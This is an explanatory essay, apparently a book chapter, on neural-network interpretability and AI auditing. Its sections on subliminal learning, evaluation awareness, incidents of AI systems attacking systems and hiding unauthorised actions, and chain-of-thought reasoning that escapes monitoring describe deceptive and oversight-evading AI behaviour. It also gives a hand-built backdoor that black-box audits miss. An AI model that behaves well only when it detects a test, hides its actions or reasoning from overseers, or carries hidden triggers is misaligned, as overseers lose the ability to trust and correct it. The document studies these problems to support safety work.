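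This is weaker evidence that one design can produce two procedures than it may seem, because Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and how far they could use learned attention, as well as the random starting weights. The Clock dominated when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak. Someone with the design and a chart of these results could have made a good guess about which procedure a network had learned, but making the chart required examining the insides of many trained networks.

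In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later revised both accounts, arguing that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate common to all the sets. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must leave remainder 10 when divided by 91. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process as majority voting among frequencies.

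In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found the same flat disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Later work supports Nanda and colleagues' scoring rule better than their account of the intermediate steps. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 and found that a fitted trigonometric formula alone gave the correct answer for every unseen pair.

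Whether there are two procedures or one depends partly on how finely one distinguishes them. The difference hardly matters for judging whether the network adds correctly, but it matters a good deal for predicting which sums it is most likely to get wrong, because a Pizza network's scores are weakest for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

Sager and colleagues show that networks can share a procedure and still differ inside. They changed how the training algorithm distributes its corrections among neurons. Every algorithm that got the network beyond memorising led to the same trigonometric procedure. But with a standard algorithm, the network relied on the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first layer, and with their modified one it relied on about 254. The networks that used more neurons were more robust when the researchers deleted some, while the others learned subtraction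 about twice as fast. These numbers varied little between random starts, so the choice of algorithm determined them. A technical report could easily mention that choice, but a reader would still need the experiment to know how it affected the network.

Much the same architecture learns a different procedure when it is trained on different data. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113. The network writes each number as a power of some base and adds the exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2<sup>3</sup> and 4 is 2<sup>2</sup>, so their product is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. Earlier researchers had every weight but missed this. They used the Fourier transform that suits addition, found a dense mixture of frequencies, and suggested that multiplication was fundamentally harder to interpret. The version that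 suits multiplication turned the mixture into a few clean waves.

### The same design with a different random seed

A stricter test keeps the whole design fixed and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks able to add the longer numbers and others mostly failing. The researchers also made 80 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave each copy's last layer new random weights, and trained each copy on the same mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format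 and others scored close to zero.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of luck in ordinary language-model training. They studied Pythia, a family of research models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. At the smaller sizes, some models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, though others with the same design did. All ten learned to do it at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. When the researchers copied attention patterns from a model that had just acquired the ability into its previous checkpoint, that checkpoint mostly gained the ability too. So the models without the ability lacked a few attention heads that attend to the right earlier words, and whether a small model ever forms these heads is partly chance.

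Other results suggest that the design determines more of the outcome. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, found that training was highly consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Random variation therefore probably matters less for the average behaviour of large models than the small-network experiments suggest. Direct evidence is scarce because training a leading model many times costs too much. Two models that behave alike could also differ inside, as the Clock and the Pizza were thought to.

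### When the training data looks harmless

A developer could publish all its training data as well as the design. Readers might then expect to see what the model would learn, and often they could, at least roughly. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which they could not. The basic experiment goes like this:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
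2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and throw away any output that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. For comparison, they ask a control student, which trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

The student often names owls more than the control does, even though its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect when the training data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

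Their main experiments relied on a fine-tuning service for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models that is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with open-weight models and confirmed the effect. The effect was larger for politicians. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

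The effect is inconsistent. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, for example when it was an elephant or a dog, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer in models that process images, and its strength also depends on the animal and the model.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. They offered a mathematical explanation for why a shared start matters. Under certain conditions, a student that starts with the teacher's original weights and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs also moves towards the teacher in other respects. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between Pythia models with different starting weights, and even between model families,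 but it was much weaker. With identical base models, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Given these results, the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that transfer requires a shared start, because both models need the same internal links between preferences and number patterns, now seems too strong.

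*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic challenge. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training small add-on matrices instead of the original weights. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 13% when the test had no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they fully fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA is not necessary. But the dependence on context is a good reason to doubt that stray preferences regularly spread this way in commercial models.

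The data may also be less hard to interpret than the classifier's score suggests. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. These lists still produced 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Part of the signal can therefore be a simple skew in the numbers, but nobody who noticed the skew would know that it had to do with bears. An automated search may reveal more. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents one that recovers prompts reflecting the hidden trait. It worked, for instance, on pairs of better and worse answers that the researchers had selected to make a model flatter its users.

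An auditor would find it more useful to know which model generated the numbers, and under what instructions, than to have the numbers themselves. That information belongs in design documentation, so subliminal learning is partly a reason to improve that documentation. Even then, the documentation would give only a vague warning that a student might have picked up a bias. Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference in a teacher's own training documents from the end to the beginning, and the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Somebody has to test the student to find out whether it has picked anything up.

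### Predictions from documentation

People can often predict what a system will do without knowing how it works, and design documentation helps them do so. Scaling laws are the best-known example. As developers add parameters and training data, a language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds such curves even for models with a few million parameters, if researchers tune training rigorously and extrapolate carefully. An outsider who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can therefore estimate how well it predicts text compared with similar models.

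But most users care about particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up could reverse a trend or remove it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that averages over many tasks improve smoothly while individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that a larger model only has a better chance of acquiring a skill. The design then supports a forecast such as "eight in ten models like this can do it", but a buyer can't tell from it whether their own model can.

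Documentation is more dependable for identifying what a model lacks. If the training data ends in March, the model will have no information about events in April unless it can look them up. If the software company trained its loan model only on salaried borrowers, the bank can tell before running any tests that it should distrust the model's scores for self-employed applicants. Documentation is less dependable for identifying what a model has learned, because a model may fail to learn something that its data contains.

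The record of the training data is hardest to replace when someone needs to check for test contamination, where a model is tested on examples it was trained on. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on about 3,831 pairs of numbers. Early in training, the network would have scored perfectly on a test of those pairs even though it could not yet add. Anyone with the list of training pairs would know to test it on the other 8,938. Outsiders usually have no equivalent list for commercial language models.

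For modular addition, engineers can predict some things about the learned procedure from the design. McCracken and colleagues derived from theory that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted that pattern. An engineer can now expect a network like Nanda and colleagues' to use a handful of frequencies, but can't tell from the design that they will be 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Researchers needed more than two years and a great many trained networks to get this far with one kind of sum, and nobody has a comparable theory for a language model.

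## How much of a large model can researchers now explain?

Researchers can now write short descriptions of individual neurons in large open-weight models that predict fairly well when those neurons activate. They can also trace the main steps a model takes to answer some questions. But nobody has explained a whole language model as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained their small adding network, for which they found a formula. Researchers disagree about how much closer the new results bring them to such an explanation, and much of the disagreement is about whether neurons are the right parts to study.

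### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

For years, most researchers thought the individual neurons in a network were not understandable. The best-known evidence was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. It makes the network harder to explain because they can't tell from its activity alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

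The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. In an example from *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this stores no extra concepts, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

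If the strength of the activity matters too, even two neurons can store five concepts, as another post on the blog, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, explains. Think of the activity of the two neurons as a point on a map, with the five concepts lying in five directions, 72° apart. A later layer can check for a concept by measuring how far the point lies in that concept's direction:

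| Concept | Direction | Reading with only "dog" present | Reading with "dog" and "heart" present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | **1** | 0.19 |
| Apple | 72° | 0.31 | **0.62** |
| Heart | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Eye | 216° | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| Chair | 288° | 0.31 | −0.5 |

When only a dog is present, "dog" gets the highest reading. When a dog and a heart are both present, their directions add up to the direction of "apple", and the network would detect an apple that isn't there. The scheme therefore works only if the stored concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of things people write about. Such errors are also less likely in a large network, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Researchers at Anthropic studied the idea in a small network that had to store 400 features with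 30 neurons, which was possible only if features shared neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions rather than neurons, researchers first have to find the directions. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each layer passes on a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Call this list *x*. The autoencoder handles it like this:

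1. An encoder turns *x* into a longer list of feature activations, *f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*). The grid *W* and the offsets *b* and *c* come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One published set of autoencoders for Llama has eight features for every number in *x*, or 32,768 per layer.
2. A decoder has one direction for each feature. It adds up the directions of the active features, in proportion to their activations, to produce a reconstruction *x̂*.
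3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …) as small as possible.

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and the rest is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researchers choose. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could copy *x* almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. If λ is very large, few features are active but the copy is poor. After training, the researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

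The penalty can also lead training to favour a false description. In the five-concept example, "dog" and "heart" together produce exactly the same point as "apple" at a strength of 0.62. Both descriptions reconstruct the point perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the true one and only 0.62λ for the false one. Such exact coincidences should be rarer with thousands of dimensions, but the penalty still favours short descriptions whether or not the model works that way.

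Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list further faults. The reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Features can split into several narrower ones, and a general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one does. The reconstruction error is also larger than it looks. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at one layer with a good autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

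Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected classifiers built on the sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they mostly did not. Attempts to use the features to make a model forget something also went poorly. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

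### Tracing the steps behind one answer

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know which features caused which others, as well as which were active. Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding this out. The most ambitious example comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025).

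The researchers first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates what the model's feed-forward parts compute, using 30 million features in place of the neurons. For each prompt, they ran this replacement model with the original's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the two models. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed the minor contributions, and grouped related features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.

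In one example, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly bypassing the Texas step. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

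In another prompt, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing them there changed the ending. Steering the model with the same features at other positions did not affect the last word. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they tried.

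These are explanations of single answers, and the interventions make them much more credible than an untested story. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their impression of how often they learned something, rather than a measured share of the model's computation. Even in the successful cases, they think they captured a small fraction of the mechanisms. They took the attention patterns as given, so the graphs do not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Some of the checks were also easier to pass than they look, because the method for changing features guarantees that certain effects inside the model will agree with the graph. The researchers therefore rely mainly on changes in what the model writes.

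### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups argued, partly on technical grounds, that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and a final weight matrix mixes their outputs into 4,096 numbers. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared autoencoder features with those mixed numbers instead of with the neurons. Using the neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of assigning credit removed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

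Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for instance, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". To check a proposed circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activity and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with everything averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with everything averaged)

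If the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the averaged model by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging only the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. They then repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons, found small groups that link a city to its state, and changed the answer by altering them. None of these experiments required training a second network.

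The boldest claims come from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) revisits the image network that made superposition popular. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network stored nothing there. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were originally easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after modern improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

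Neurons in many recent language models can produce negative as well as positive numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron separately, as a "neuron pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

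The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress, because the two figures come from different models, tools and ways of counting. For example, a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. But better models and tools probably account for much of the change. Cammarata's explanation for many neurons that look polysemantic is that their functions develop from one another during training. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which seems unrelated to "iy" to anyone who hasn't seen the middle step.

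Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide the companion measurements, also from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many separate groups of neurons, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers report three main results:

- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts for every token, and the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%.
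- Most neurons had a single job, or one that mattered far more than any other. The researchers judged this by a neuron's connections as well as by the texts that activate it. They still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.
- AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they examined. A second model, given the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.

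They also used the descriptions to simulate neurons. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and restoring the activity its description predicts should repair some of the damage. When the neurons were highly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured a cause of the neurons' firing, since those texts did not exist when the agents formed their ideas.

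In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active both in texts about password cracking and in texts about the Gospels. It promotes the word "John" in both, once for the hacking tool John the Ripper and once for the evangelist, though it would look polysemantic from its activations alone. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons were related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

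Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer could mistakenly report in good faith that knowledge had been removed, even with test scores to support the claim.

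### Objections to the neuron results

Whether a neuron has "one job" depends on how broadly researchers define a job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A strict judge could count these as three jobs. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices and treats it as a rough guide. When only strong activations are counted, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%, though the samples were small. The more important claim is that a neuron's jobs are related, which would hold even if the percentage changed considerably.

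The 2.9% loss figure came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
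| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the descriptions of 286,000 neurons at one per second would take a person more than three days, and that would cover only one token. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons, because a few hundred neurons may determine whether the model predicts "like" or "likes", while the model needs far more to predict every aspect of the next word as well as before. Researchers can therefore hope to answer specific questions about a large model long before they can describe everything it does.

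The same study found that Goodfire had left out a "shared expert", a group of neurons that handles every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neatness seemed to come from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used.

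Results also depend on the text that researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most valuable in unfamiliar situations, so researchers should test them on gibberish, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to get round the model's safeguards. The 95% accuracy also depends on the passages used, because telling a passage that activates a neuron from a random one is easy if the two have different subjects. And if a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. Researchers can avoid depending on a choice of text by working from the weights alone. The method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva,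 2026) splits a neuron's weights into parts that each line up with a small set of words, without running the model.

It is also hard to predict the whole model's behavior from its labelled parts. Tigges and colleagues' simulations undo most of the damage from switching off a neuron, but small errors in hundreds of thousands of simulated neurons could together make the model useless. The labels may also obscure how the parts combine. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons writing to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their contributions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the stream but not in the neurons. If so, Cammarata can be right about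 the neurons even if the information passed between them remains hard to interpret.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. In another experiment, two directions each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt searched for these directions on purpose, so they are not evidence that ordinary neurons behave this way, but they are a good reason to test what a combination of parts does instead of guessing from the parts' names.

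Most of this evidence comes from models that anyone can download. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is probably not an obstacle. The leading companies do not publish their architectures, though, and testingthewaters notes that outsiders cannot know whether the techniques would work on those companies' models. The companies could test this. Published design documentation would help outsiders explain the computation a closed model has learned, because it would at least show how closely the model resembles the ones researchers have studied.

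### Why the laboratories changed their priorities

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have stopped making a complete explanation their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, was also the first author of the study of the adding network, so the team presumably knew what a full explanation involves. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", though it could not rule out getting there with more time and investment. It had also found it easy to fool itself about progress. For example, a lower reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder looks like progress, but nobody could say how low the error had to be before the features became useful.

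The team now starts from a practical problem and picks a task that measures progress on it. Its main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, when the rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted from its internal activity a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the rest of the model worked. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple technique had been more effective than complex ones.

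Anthropic's own team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on December 3, 2026 that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and they cannot wait for a complete theory. The announcement came only ten days after the two posts on neurons, so it should not be read as a judgment that neurons had failed. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

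Critics fear that the practical approach will leave the original question unanswered. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability against methods that never look inside a model, the work that survives will be whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it shows how the model works. One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries.

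*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by someone at OpenAI in a personal capacity, argues for trying to understand models fully. It compares testing a model from outside with debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer for hours. It adds that future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. The essay acknowledges that full understanding is far off, since every existing technique scores exactly zero by the strictest measures its author can think of.

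The most persuasive reply to the essay is that it is unclear what "full understanding" could mean. A model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Researchers could try to understand only the part that matters for one question, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. This is difficult in practice because other parts sometimes compensate when researchers switch one off. The defenders of full understanding may therefore have to settle for very good evidence about particular questions, which is fairly close to what DeepMind's team wants.

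### Models built to be understood

Another response is to build models that people can understand from the start, as Rudin argues in the paper on high-stakes decisions discussed earlier. An explanation that agreed with a black box in every case could replace it, but one that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected cannot tell which group they are in. Rudin also disputes that developers must give up accuracy to get a simple model, at least when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful facts.

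This argument is strong in the bank's case. An applicant's income, debts and late payments each mean something on their own, and a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for each may predict defaults about as well as a neural network. The nurse could then check her own score by hand. If the bank prefers a network, it should show that the extra accuracy justifies losing that check. The argument applies less easily to language models, because their inputs are sequences of tokens that mean little on their own, and nobody has built a scorecard that can write text as these models do.

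As a compromise, OpenAI researchers trained small language models called weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This made the circuits for particular tasks much simpler. A well-known 2022 study of an ordinary model needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and it did not try to explain the feed-forward parts. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain a behaviour of similar complexity in a sparse model, and a researcher can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

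However, the researchers chose those circuits, and neurons picked at random from a sparse model are much less clear. The method also cannot scale to the largest models. The author hopes for an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, whose recurring patterns might make the next model easier to understand. Another idea is to explain a narrow range of an existing model's behaviour by linking a sparse model to part of it. Neither would help a customer who wants an explanation of a current commercial model.

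### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning is a much easier way to find out how it reached its answer. Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they reply. Anyone can follow these steps without special tools, and developers use them to watch for misbehaviour.

But a chain of thought is part of the model's output, and the computation that produces it can include steps that never appear in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" without writing "Texas", although its Texas features helped determine the answer. A chain of thought is therefore evidence about the computation. It becomes a Level 4 explanation only if somebody tests it, for instance by changing a step to see whether the answer changes.

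A model's written reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence of how it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings are easier to believe because companies have little to gain from admitting such things about their own products. However, they concern only two models, and a model that can solve problems without writing out the steps may still write them out. Still, developers can no longer assume that a model needs to write down a complicated plan to carry it out.

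This concern is one of the main reasons Anthropic now wants tools that monitor internal activity directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) presented a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. It revealed intermediate reasoning that the models had not written down, and the researchers altered the concepts to check how much that reasoning mattered. Other tools use a second language model to translate internal activity into sentences. The sentences are pleasant to read, but *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the translating model can make up reasoning that never took place, and a reader cannot tell which part of the activity a sentence came from.

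## What can investigators discover with documents, with code and with weights?

Investigators rarely need a complete explanation of a model. They usually want to know whether it has a particular fault, such as a hidden bias or a dangerous ability, and their chances of finding one depend partly on what the developer lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

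- With black-box access, auditors can query a system and study its outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they have the weights and all the internal activity, and they can train the model further.
- With outside-the-box access, they have information about the system, such as documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

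Outside-the-box access is broader than design documentation (Level 2) because it can include code and data (Level 3) and unpublished test results (Level 1). An auditor can have it without being able to use the model.

### The argument against relying on black-box audits

Suppose the company that sold the loan model wants certain people to get loans, and hides a trick in the model's 21 numbers. Three of the four neurons ignore debts and late payments. They subtract €41,362, €41,372 and €41,382 from the applicant's income, and output zero if the result is negative. The output neuron adds the outputs of neurons 1 and 3, and subtracts twice the output of neuron 2:

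| Income | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €41,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| €41,372 | 10 | 0 | 0 | **+10** |
| €42,000 | 638 | 628 | 618 | 638 − 1,256 + 618 = 0 |

Anyone who knows to report an income of €41,372 gets ten extra points. The trick works only within a €20 range, so an auditor who tests every €1,000 from €20,000 to €100,000 makes 81 queries and misses it. A random income between those limits would fall in the range about once in 4,000 tries. Knowing the architecture wouldn't help, because a model without the trick would also have four neurons. The training data might contain a clue, unless the company edited the weights by hand. But an auditor with the weights would see three neurons that respond only to income and switch on within €20 of each other.

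Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that a system is free of faults. Auditors' choice of queries also biases the results, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem.

Auditors who have a language model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. They use tests like these because nobody can find a trick in a model just by reading its billions of weights. Casper and colleagues note that people first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, using an open-weight model.

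One of their examples, auditing whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear, is less convincing. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be good evidence that the model treats both groups alike. But a capable language model probably represents a user's politics, if only to follow the conversation, so even a model that treats both groups alike would seldom pass this test.

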